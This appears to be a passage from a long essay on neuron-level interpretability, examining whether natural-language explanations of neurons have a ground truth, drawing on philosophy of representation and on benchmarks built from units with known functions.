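The simplest proposal for a ground truth is the shortest sentence that fits well enough. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that simplicity can be measured in several ways, such as by the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

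Another of their virtues shows how accuracy and simplicity trade off. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it lower the value of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose, with complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, that "string instruments" has a complexity of 20 and gives the recorded firings a probability of 2⁻³⁰. Its value is −30 − 20 = −50. Adding "and bow ties" costs 15 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁰, for a value of −10 − 35 = −45, so the longer explanation is better. In a vocabulary that needs 25 bits for the addition, the longer explanation gets −55 and the shorter one wins.

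More text makes the vocabulary matter less. With ten times as much text of the same kind, the logarithms grow tenfold, and the longer explanation scores higher in either vocabulary, with −135 or −145 against −320 for the shorter one. But more text also makes it worthwhile to mention rarer exceptions, so the best explanation keeps growing until it is no longer the short sentence that people wanted. The definition also requires only that no small change would improve the explanation, so several quite different explanations can all be hard to vary.

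Choosing a particular measure of simplicity can sometimes restore a unique answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length, instead of by the number of active features, did this for explanations built from features. The answer is unique under that measure, which someone still has to defend. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to single out one explanation. They also doubt that it is reasonable to reject an entirely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron.

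### Is a useful explanation good enough?

An engineer may feel that the search for ground truth is a distraction. Without it, researchers too easily judge an explanation by whether it looks right, and a practical test is better than that. An explanation is good enough if it helps someone find a fault or predict what will happen when a neuron is removed. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this argument was effective. Critics had warned that certain interventions might work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model.

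Practical tests can expose a bad explanation without any ground truth, but a test can also succeed for a reason other than the one the explanation gives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social situations in a dead fish. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They beat guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used activations from copies of BERT with random weights. Such a classifier is useful for sorting reviews, but its success isn't evidence that training gave BERT a representation of sentiment.

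An explanation's usefulness also depends on how and where it is used. If a neuron labeled "lung opacity" actually responds to one hospital's markings, the label may be useful for years at that hospital but dangerous at any other. People who act on an explanation in new conditions need it to be right about those conditions, and past successes can't guarantee that.

### Three diagnoses

The lack of ground truth could mean that a correct explanation exists but nobody has found it, that the correct explanation depends on people's choices, or that some units have no correct explanation.

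*A Mathematical Philosophy* defends a version of the first view, that a network which generalises well contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which researchers try to recover. Its main support is the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, that theories which keep making accurate new predictions are probably close to the truth because their success would otherwise be a miracle. The paper applies this argument first to networks, which predict new data well, and then to researchers' explanations that predict what happens at every layer. Barez and colleagues are similarly hopeful. They accept that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism is the only one behind a behaviour, but they regard this as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

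This diagnosis needs premises 2 and 5, which explain why neither training nor human judgement provides the answer. It needs premise 4 only for the records that researchers have now. It also requires that the ties would not survive every possible test, which is its weakest point. In the XOR network, thousands of incompatible explanations perfectly met the standards that the researchers applied, so an explanation can meet those standards without being true, and meeting them can't show which explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published explanations of one model that both seemed valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Someone who believes in the ur-explanation can say that at least one of them is wrong, but still needs evidence to show which.

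The second diagnosis is that a right explanation exists only relative to a dataset, a vocabulary and a purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise with three choices: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. Once researchers have fixed all three, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, though several explanations may tie for best. For a neuron, researchers might ask how it responds to concert reviews, admit short English phrases as explanations, and measure errors by correlation.

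*A Mathematical Philosophy* accepts part of this view, though it also maintains that there is an ur-explanation. It says the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts they already have and what they want to do, and it quotes the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The two positions are compatible if the facts about the network don't depend on anyone's choices but the best summary of those facts does.

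The second diagnosis needs premise 3 and a stronger reading of premise 4, on which some ties remain until people make these choices. It doesn't need premise 5, because measurements can decide between explanations once the choices are fixed. It is the most plausible of the three diagnoses for input claims, since changing the corpus or the metric can reverse which of two explanations scores higher. But researchers can choose the questions so that a favourite explanation wins. *The Dead Salmons* concedes this danger and asks researchers to state their choices openly.

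The third diagnosis is that no sentence correctly describes some units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes methods that rely on the highest activations for ignoring the possibility that a neuron has no well-defined function. A network could also have a good ur-explanation in which a particular neuron never appears, because the explanation's terms are patterns spread over many neurons. Or a unit could track something people have no concept for. *A Mathematical Philosophy* calls concepts that can't be translated into human terms "alien" and expresses the hope that few of them matter, but leaves the arguments for this hope to future work.

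None of the five premises implies the third diagnosis. Premise 4 concerns sentences that fit about equally well, but under the third diagnosis even the best sentence fits badly. The diagnosis needs another premise, that no sentence short enough to be useful describes the unit adequately on any reasonable dataset. Researchers can establish this for a fixed list of 1,000 concepts by testing them all, but not for English, because there may always be a better sentence that nobody has tried.

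## Whether there is a fact about what a neuron represents

Suppose a neuron in an image model has the explanation "dogs". In a set of 1,000 photographs, it fires on all 45 that show a dog and also on 5 that show a fox at dusk. Someone who reads "dogs" as an input claim will treat the foxes as evidence against the explanation, while someone who reads it as "this neuron detects dogs" may treat them as errors by the neuron. Similarly, when toast sets off a smoke alarm, we say the alarm was wrong rather than that it detects both smoke and toast.

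The choice between these readings changes how accurate the explanation is and can reverse which of two competing explanations is more accurate, even though the record stays the same.

| Explanation | As a claim about when the neuron fires | If the neuron's function is to detect dogs |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | covers 45 of 50 firings, so recall is 0.9 | true, and the neuron makes 5 errors |
| "dogs, and foxes at dusk" | covers all 50 firings, so recall is 1 | false, because it includes the neuron's errors |

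If we could treat every mismatch between a neuron and its explanation as the neuron's error, no explanation would be false. "Musical instruments" would be true of a neuron that fires only on violins, because we could count its failure to fire on drums as an error. To call something an error, we need a standard for what the neuron should do, and that standard can't come from the explanation we are testing. Nobody designed the neuron, so it lacks the kind of standard that a smoke alarm has because someone designed it to detect smoke.

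The same question arises for the X-ray neuron that Yan and colleagues imagined, which is explained as "lung opacity" but responds to a hospital's markings. It could be a bad detector of opacity or a good detector of markings. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, though in an attention head instead of a neuron. The head favoured a corner of the image over the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. In those images, the corner received on average 57.5 times as much attention as the lungs, compared with 0.77 times in the others. In one X-ray, the patch with the printed text "D CLINO" received 68 times the attention it would have received if attention were spread evenly. These figures are good evidence that the head responds to printed text, but they can't settle whether it is failing to attend to the lungs or succeeding at finding text.

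### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind know this difficulty as the disjunction problem, a name Jerry Fodor gave it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. Suppose a brain state represents whatever causes it. Dogs cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might then represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it would be accurate when a horse causes it. A similar problem arises because the dog causes the state through the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on the retina. It isn't obvious why the state should represent the dog and not the light or the pattern.

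The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an error as a mismatch between a representation's target and its content. If someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the target is the paper and the content is "cat". Many philosophers think a state that could never be wrong in this way isn't a representation, so they want a theory of content that allows for error.

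The simplest theories, based on correlation, don't allow for misrepresentation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At Level 1, correlation, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The dog neuron represents both dogs and foxes at dusk, so its response to a fox is not an error. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who reaches to the wrong side of an object because their glasses flip the image. The person's brain still carries as much information about the object's location as before, so correlation gives no reason to say that it misrepresents the location.

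Much work on neurons uses "represents" in roughly this sense. Yan and colleagues mention the common criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can be used to classify inputs by that concept. The foxes would lower the dog neuron's score on such a test, but the score wouldn't show whether the explanation or the neuron was at fault.

### Functions and the frog

Fred Dretske's theory also starts from information, but adds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and others explain such functions by history. The philosopher Larry Wright gave a simple formula for this:

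the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z

For example, hearts are there because they pump blood. Most theories of this kind tie function to what earlier hearts did, so a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. This makes error possible. If the dog neuron is there because it responded to dogs, its response to the fox is an error.

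Wright's formula needs some restriction, as Wright later conceded. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does, but conducting electricity isn't its function. Many philosophers therefore hold that a trait has a function only if a process of selection produced it.

Even with selection, it can be unclear what the function is. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. When certain cells in its brain respond to a pellet, the response is an error if their function is to detect food, but correct if their function is to detect small moving things. Natural selection doesn't seem to settle which function they have, because most small moving things around the frog's ancestors were food, so detecting one meant detecting the other. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024)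 traces this kind of complaint about functions to Fodor.

Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs that resembled worms only in general shape and movement. This suggests that frogs find prey by its shape and movement, but the brain cells involved could still represent food. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls snapping at prey, but they still disagree about what it represents.

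Philosophers also disagree about how serious the disjunction problem is. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing theories fail to solve it and proposes a new version of the function-based approach. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said that nobody had properly solved it, though the blogger thought the theories had made important progress. Researchers who want to know what a neuron represents therefore have no agreed theory to apply.

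### What training supplies in place of natural selection

Selection doesn't have to mean evolution, so it can apply to a neuron even though a neuron has no ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau's theory includes learning and Dretske's includes conditioning as forms of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, where the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing error during training.

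For a single neuron, this can be made quite exact. Let L be the network's error on one training photograph, a the neuron's activation, h the list of numbers the neuron receives, and η a small step size. If the neuron uses ReLU and fires on the photograph, one step of basic training changes its weights from w to

w − η × (∂L/∂a) × h

Here ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the error would rise if the activation rose slightly. If firing on a fox pushes the network towards a wrong answer, this rate is positive, and the step makes the neuron fire less on that photograph. If firing on a dog helps, the rate is negative, and the step makes the neuron fire more. So each firing on a training photograph can be judged by whether a stronger activation would have made the error larger or smaller. Anyone with the training data and saved copies of the network could calculate this, whereas the frog's evolutionary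 history is mostly lost.

However, this standard covers only the training data. If the data contained no foxes at dusk, no training step penalized the neuron for firing on them. "Dogs" and "dogs, and foxes at dusk" then fit the training history equally well, just as "food" and "small moving things" equally fit the frog's evolutionary history.

The standard also doesn't show which of two descriptions gives the X-ray neuron's function, since training rewarded both. If the markings predicted pneumonia in the training data, firing on them reduced the error. One could then say that the neuron's function is to detect markings. In that case "lung opacity" would be false, and the neuron would be making no mistake at a second hospital, even if its response to the markings there led to wrong diagnoses. But one could also say that its function is to help diagnose pneumonia, and that it fails to do this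 at the second hospital.

In language models, it can even be unclear whether a neuron's function is to track words or the things they refer to. Training rewards correct predictions of the next token, so the function of a neuron that fires on "Paris" might be to track the word and not the city. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether language models represent facts about real things or only how words are used.

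Theories based on history also have an odd consequence, which Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a living person. If content requires the right history, the duplicate's brain states represent nothing, although they work just like the original's. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce the same weights as GPT-2 XL. Each neuron would have the same activations and effects as in the real model, so every explanation would get the same score, yet according to these theories none of the neurons would have a function.

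As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content but thinks it could acquire some by learning from success and failure. A randomly generated GPT-2 XL that learned nothing afterwards would presumably still have no content. People who find this hard to accept may prefer to look for content in what a network does now.

### How later layers use the neuron

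On some theories, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose the dog neuron's firing makes later layers raise the score for "dog", and the network labels the fox a dog. The neuron's effect would have been right for a dog, so it misrepresented the fox. But suppose instead that later layers combine its output with that of a neuron that fires on bushy tails, and the network correctly answers "fox". The dog neuron contributed to a right answer, and "dog-like body" seems a better account of what it represents. The neuron could have the same activations in both networks, so its activations alone can't show which account is right.

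Baker and colleagues place actual use at Level 3. At Level 2, a state needs only to be potentially useful, meaning that it carries information that is relevant to some goal or is in a form that later stages could use. They illustrate this with a region of the human brain that responds to faces, supposing that it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the region represents "face or outlet". If we assume that its task is to recognise people, its responses to outlets are errors, but Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about what the task is. Interventions can establish that a network uses a neuron, but several descriptions of what the neuron represents may still fit, as with the frog.

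Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in publications. Some visitors used a lower level in publications than in their thinking, and none used a higher one. The poll was small and informal, but neuron explanations often show a similar gap. Saying that a neuron "represents" a concept suggests that the network uses the concept, but the evidence may be only a list of texts on which the neuron fired.

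Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a more precise account of use. On their account, part of a network represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information to perform the task, and the part could misrepresent the property. To identify such parts, they compare the network with a simpler algorithm and check whether changes to one have the same effects as corresponding changes to the other.

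In one of their examples, the task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. An algorithm can check the first pair, check the second and compare the results. The result of the second check represents "these two are the same" because of its place in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that carries out these steps. If x₃ and x₄ are the numbers for the second pair, two of its neurons compute

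h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the numbers are 3 and 3, both activations are 0. If they are 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and if they are 3 and 5, the activations are 0 and 2. The objects are therefore the same exactly when the two activations are equal. The best explanation of h₃ alone would be "the third number is larger than the fourth". This is accurate, but it doesn't mention sameness, which only the two neurons together represent.

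A problem like the fox problem appears here too. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. The network misrepresents this pair if we interpret it using the original algorithm, but not if we use a second algorithm that has the exception built in and matches the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that may be more accurate. Such a preference could be justified because simpler algorithms tend to predict better, or because a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

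The first reason can help with the dog neuron. Suppose that in a larger set of photographs the neuron also fires on a wolf in fog and a blurred goat, but on few other animals. "Dogs", with occasional errors, would then be a simple and useful account. If it instead fires on every fox and jackal, "dog-like animals" is about as simple and more accurate, and we no longer need to call the foxes errors. For cases in between, the answer depends on how many exceptions people will accept for a simpler explanation.

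### Do single units have content at all?

Trained networks are rarely organized as neatly as the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier researchers couldn't match the algorithm's steps to groups of neurons in a network trained on the same task. They found a match only after rotating the layer's activations, which replaces the neurons with directions that combine them. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the parts of a network that carry content are generally not individual neurons.

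Duede (2023) goes further in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*. Duede accepts that internal states represent in the sense of playing a useful role, but sees no good reason to believe that single units stand for particular aspects of the world, as the variables in an equation can stand for height and weight. If a network spreads each concept over all its units, a small change to the training data, or simply training again, can change what every unit contributes. Even when a unit correlates with some feature of the world, the correlation does not establish what the unit means.

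This is a good argument against assuming that each unit has a meaning, but it doesn't show that none does. An employee may end up doing a company's accounts by chance, but there is still a fact about who does them. How widely a network spreads its concepts is also an empirical question. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons can control subject–verb agreement, which suggests that some behaviours depend on a small part of the network.

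Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds only weak evidence that single units meet the definition that Ronge and colleagues later borrowed, which requires a unit to be active on a concept and to play that concept's role in the network's predictions. In the original Network Dissection study, even the best examples had an IoU of only about 0.3 with a concept, and a score of 0.04 was enough to count as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

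The low IoU scores are a serious problem for the claim that these units represent the concepts. The small effects of removal are a smaller problem, because other units may carry the same information. Freiesleben expects removing all 37 airplane units to make little difference, but doesn't report testing this. Freiesleben also cites experiments in which networks did as well or better when training discouraged units from responding to particular classes. So networks don't need class-specific units to perform well, though some may have them anyway.

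### Working out meanings from relations

If a neuron's content isn't fixed by the neuron alone, its relations to other neurons might fix it. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested whether such relations are enough to identify what output neurons stand for. The networks classified images of handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each stood for without running the networks on any images.

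Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of each pair of output neurons, which gives a ten-by-ten table for each network. The neurons for 4 and 9, for example, might have similar weights because the digits look alike. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order, then went through all 3,628,800 possible orders of a new network's neurons to find the one whose table best matched this average.

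The method identified every output neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off hidden neurons at random. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, compared with 10% by chance. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so good performance doesn't guarantee that a neuron's relations reveal what it stands for. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in either order.

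One objection is that the method needs someone to interpret the network from outside, since the reference networks come with labels. Lässig replies that the method discovers structure that is already there, whereas the rule for reading a file as a picture or as music is a convention. This reply is partly fair, because the relations do distinguish one neuron from another, but the names of the digits still come from the reference networks. Lässig also acknowledges that the method is given some context, such as that the networks classify digits.

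More importantly for neuron explanations, the correct answer was already known for these output neurons, unlike for hidden ones. If a hidden neuron had the same relations in many networks, this would be evidence that it plays the same role in each, but it would not show whether to describe that role as detecting dogs or dog-like animals.

### "Represents" as shorthand

Given these difficulties, one option is to stop looking for a further fact. On a deflationary view, "this neuron represents dogs" is shorthand for an input claim and a causal claim: the neuron fires mostly on dogs, and changing its activation changes how the network handles them. Freiesleben's definition comes close to this. Baker and colleagues are sympathetic to a similar view, and think that once we recognise several useful notions of representation, it matters less which is the real one. It still makes sense to ask whether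 a brain really has the structure that a given notion requires.

On this view, once we know when the neuron fires and what its firing does, there is nothing more to find out about the fox. The neuron fires on all 45 dogs and 5 foxes, which raises the score for "dog", so the network mislabels the foxes. This explains the mislabelling without deciding whether the neuron itself was wrong. The network's answer does count as wrong, because people had already decided what its answers should mean.

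A deflationist can still call a neuron's response an error relative to a stated purpose. This is a reply to the objection that the deflationary view gives up the idea of a neuron's being mistaken, which many philosophers consider essential to representation. If a hospital wants to use the X-ray neuron to find lung opacity, the neuron's response to printed markings is an error, but the same response is correct for an engineer who wants to find images with those markings. Both can judge the response without knowing what the neuron represents in some deeper sense.

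The view also fits poorly with neurons whose inputs and effects don't match, such as the "title" neuron in OPT-66B. Saying that this neuron "represents 'title'" is confusing, and reporting its inputs and effects separately is clearer.

Some questions may need a richer notion of representation. Williams and colleagues discuss attempts to detect lies by comparing a model's answers with its internal "beliefs". On the usual philosophical definition, a liar makes a statement without believing it to be true. A unit that fires on false sentences could satisfy an input claim even if the model's answers didn't depend on it. A causal claim would rule out that case, but it is disputed whether satisfying a causal claim is enough for belief. For an explanation such as "dogs", this dispute matters much less, and the deflationary reading covers most of what people want to know.

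## Testing explanations on neurons whose function is known

Researchers can avoid the dispute about what a neuron represents by testing explanations on units whose function was fixed in advance. Some of these are the output neurons of ordinary classifiers, which each correspond to a named class. Researchers can also write a rule in words, build something that follows it, and check whether an explainer can recover the rule. These tests have a right answer, but they are evidence about ordinary hidden neurons only if methods that work on known units also work on unknown ones.

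### Output neurons

Training pushes an image classifier's "coffee mug" output neuron to activate strongly on pictures of coffee mugs and weakly on everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, most of them output neurons, to test which metrics can be used to identify a correct explanation.

They scored every neuron against every concept on a list and ranked all the pairs. Three neurons and three concepts make nine pairs, three of them correct. If the correct pairs come first, second and fourth, precision at those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which averages 0.92. A metric that ranks all the correct pairs first gets 1. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 concepts, only one pair in 1,000 is correct, so a random ranking would get about 0.001.

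| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation (compares only rank order) | 0.09 |

The five metrics that had passed the sanity checks did best. Correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66 for the same neurons and explanations when the researchers computed it on the less demanding mixture of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most strongly.

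An output neuron's label describes what it was trained to detect, but the neuron may have learned something else. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) studied a model trained to distinguish four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tended to appear against a particular type of background. On test pictures that paired breeds with different backgrounds, the model was right 73% of the time. They then used MAIA, a vision-language model that runs experiments on a network's units, to pick 22 hidden units that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier that used only those units was right 84% of the time. The original output neurons had evidently relied partly on the backgrounds, so their labels were incomplete.

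This is a minor problem for comparing metrics, because "corgi" can fit a neuron better than any other class name even if the neuron also responds to beaches. It is a bigger problem for testing explainers that write free text. The explanation "corgis on beaches" might be more accurate than the label "corgi", but a strict comparison with the label would count "on beaches" as a mistake.

### Functions that researchers write

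Researchers can also write the function themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. An explainer can try any input and see the output, but can't look inside the function. About 1,000 functions do arithmetic and another 1,000 manipulate strings, for example by reversing a word.

The functions most like neurons return a number for how closely a word relates to a subject, such as plants and botany. There are 140 of these, and 60 more respond to either of two subjects. To run them, Schwettmann and colleagues instructed Vicuna, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word belonged to the subject and 0 if it didn't. With p₁ and p₀ as the model's probabilities for the two answers, the artificial neuron's activation is

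s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The average s was 0.85 on words that people had listed for the right subject and 0.08 on words from other subjects, so the artificial neurons follow their descriptions well but not perfectly. As with output neurons, the answer key describes what the unit was intended to do. If Vicuna wrongly classifies a word as unrelated to plants, an explanation that includes this exception describes the unit better than the key does.

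The best agent that Schwettmann and colleagues tested failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It typically captured the overall behaviour but missed local details. For example, a function might return a country's capital, but return "undefined" for countries in Asia. An explainer that tries only Germany and Peru will miss the exception. Today's models are far stronger, so the 48% is now mainly of historical interest. It was also a poor estimate of the failure rate on neurons, because most of the functions involve arithmetic or strings.

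Rott Shaham and colleagues made similar artificial neurons for images. They built 85 of them using software that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names, and took the software's confidence as the activation. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or trucks, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts came from a collection of human descriptions of real neurons.

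Human judges saw each neuron's true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older method that captions only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Interpretability researchers had also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA, and the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to theirs 53% of the time.

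These percentages show which description was closer to the label, not how often either was right. For a neuron labeled "tail", one comparison was between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it is too narrow if the neuron also fires on smooth tails.

For language models, Bills and colleagues made "neuron puzzles", texts with invented activations that fit a chosen function. An explainer receives each puzzle in the same format as a real neuron's record. Lee and colleagues used 19 puzzles to compare their ways of formatting the explainer's input. They measured the cosine similarity between a vector representing the meaning of each explanation and one representing the meaning of the correct answer. The averages ranged from 0.841 to 0.851 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and from 0.856 to 0.866 with GPT-4.

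It is hard to tell from these figures how many puzzles the explainers solved. On the same scale, GPT-3.5's explanations of randomly chosen real neurons had an average similarity of 0.82–0.85 to OpenAI's explanations, most of which predicted activations poorly. Either the two explainers often made the same mistakes, or this measure gives high values even to quite different phrases, which would make it a poor way to compare explanations with the right answers.

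These kinds of artificial neurons aren't part of a larger network, so they can test an input claim but not a causal claim about a neuron's effect on the network. The puzzles also have no weights, so they can't test an explainer that works from a feature's decoder direction.

### Pictures made from the explanation

A different approach makes inputs with known content instead of units with known functions. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test an explanation in three steps. They give it to an image generator as a prompt, record the neuron's activations on the resulting pictures, and compare these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Their main score is the share of pairs, each with one generated picture and one photograph, in which the generated picture activates the neuron more:

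AUC = (pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

A neuron that ignores the concept scores about 0.5. The test doesn't require knowing the neuron's function, because the prompt supplies a label for each picture if the generator follows the prompt.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers. The true class names scored 0.98–0.99 on average, while randomly chosen class names scored 0.44–0.49. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more strongly, on average, than real photographs of the same class. Explanations of hidden neurons generally scored lower in early layers than in late ones.

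The check on output neurons is useful but easy to pass, because a random class name is usually far from the right one. A score that distinguishes "coffee mug" from "submarine" may not distinguish "coffee mug" from "white coffee mug". Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every dog and 0 on everything else, 50 of 1,000 control photographs show dogs, and half of the pictures generated for the explanation "animals" show dogs.

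| Explanation | Generated pictures with activation 1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | all | 0.95 |
| "black Labradors" | all | 0.95 |
| "animals" | half | 0.475 |

The score penalises explanations that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. Tests on generated text have the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues also found it when they ran their sanity checks on real units. When they deleted half of the correct labels, Kopf and colleagues' main score fell for only 53% of units.

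*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses generated pictures, citing the lack of ground truth, but scores labels differently. For each neuron, it measures the average activation on pictures of every label in a set, then rescales these averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If three labels produce average activations of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the best label in the set gets a perfect score even though the neuron hardly responds to it.

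### Networks that follow a known program

To test causal claims against a known answer, researchers need to know how a whole network works. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which step each part carries out. InterpBench is a set of transformers trained to carry out particular steps in particular parts. With either, researchers can use the program to predict how changing a part should affect the output, then check the prediction.

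A compiler can give each variable of a program its own place in the network, whereas ordinary training may spread a variable over many neurons or use one neuron for several variables. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks because they lack the spreading and reuse that make ordinary networks hard to explain. Even knowing the exact program a network runs may not give us a sentence describing each neuron. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons together represented that two objects were the same, but neither did so alone.

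If researchers only train a network to give the outputs of a known function, they know even less about what happens inside. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes a public challenge of this kind. Contestants received a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into two groups, and had to work out the secret rule behind the labels. They knew that the rule was simple and that the network classified 95.58% of test images correctly.

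Someone who found the rule would therefore still mispredict the network's output on about 440 of every 10,000 such images. To explain those as well, they would have to learn what the network does instead of following the rule. The rule also describes only the output. As the XOR network showed, many arrangements of hidden neurons can compute the same function, so knowing the function doesn't explain what each hidden neuron does.

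### Other explanations as the answer key

The easiest reference to obtain is an explanation that already exists. *SAEVerbalizer*, from August 2026, uses Neuronpedia's explanations as references, keeping only those that a language model rates as specific and consistent with their examples. A judge then decides whether the new explanation of each feature agrees with the old one.

The best version of the explainer agreed with the references on 52.3% and 56.1% of features in two general test sets, and on 80.5% in a third set of features that the SAE's design favours. The same language model without the special training agreed with the references at most 2.5% of the time, so the training clearly improved agreement. According to the paper, the explainer may inherit errors from the references.

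Suppose 80% of the reference explanations are right. An explainer that copies every reference, including the errors, scores 100% for agreement, while one that is right about every feature scores only 80%. When an explainer is poor, rising agreement is good evidence that it is improving. Near the top of the scale, rising agreement may only mean that the explainer is reproducing more of the references' errors.

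Two explanations can agree closely and still miss something. For one SAE feature, Neuronpedia's explanation is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the new explainer's is "lively atmosphere". The strongest activation is consistently on the word "lively", which also describes debates and music in the examples, so "the word 'lively'" may be a better explanation than either.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by focusing on neurons for which OpenAI's explanations had high simulation scores. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found many errors even among the highest-scoring explanations.

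Even human descriptions can be unreliable references because, as Kopf and colleagues point out, annotators usually see only the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly. An automatic explanation can therefore closely match a human one even if both are wrong about the neuron's other activations.

### From known units to unknown ones

These tests support only the claim that an explainer gives right answers on units whose function is known. People who use them to choose an explainer for hidden neurons also assume that those neurons are similar to the tested units in the ways that matter, and conclude that the explainer will mostly be right about them too.

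Suppose an explainer is right about a share r of the known units, and a share s of real neurons are similar enough for this success rate to carry over. If nothing is known about the other neurons, the success rate on all real neurons can lie anywhere between

s × r and s × r + (1 − s)

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.3, that is between 27% and 97%. Testing more units of the same kind makes the estimate of r more precise but leaves s unknown.

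We have good reasons to think that s is well below 1. Researchers build each test unit to fit a phrase, so every test unit has a short, accurate explanation. Nobody knows how many hidden neurons have one. Rott Shaham and colleagues also had to leave out concepts that their software couldn't find in pictures, such as edge detection and the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals and bicycle tyres share.

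Omitting the wheel-and-spoke pattern is a particular problem because MAIA is instructed to list separate concepts joined by "OR" if a neuron responds to more than one. Such a list is correct for an artificial neuron built from two unrelated concepts, but for a real neuron that responds to radial patterns, "flowers OR bicycle wheels" would look just as good and miss what the inputs have in common. If Cammarata is right that much apparent polysemanticity comes from shared patterns nobody has noticed, this mistake could be common.

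*NeuronScope* (2026) argues that methods which give only one description of a naturally polysemantic neuron produce vague generalisations. The artificial polysemantic neurons combine just two concepts, each easy to name, so an explainer that handles them may still fail on a real neuron that responds to seven.

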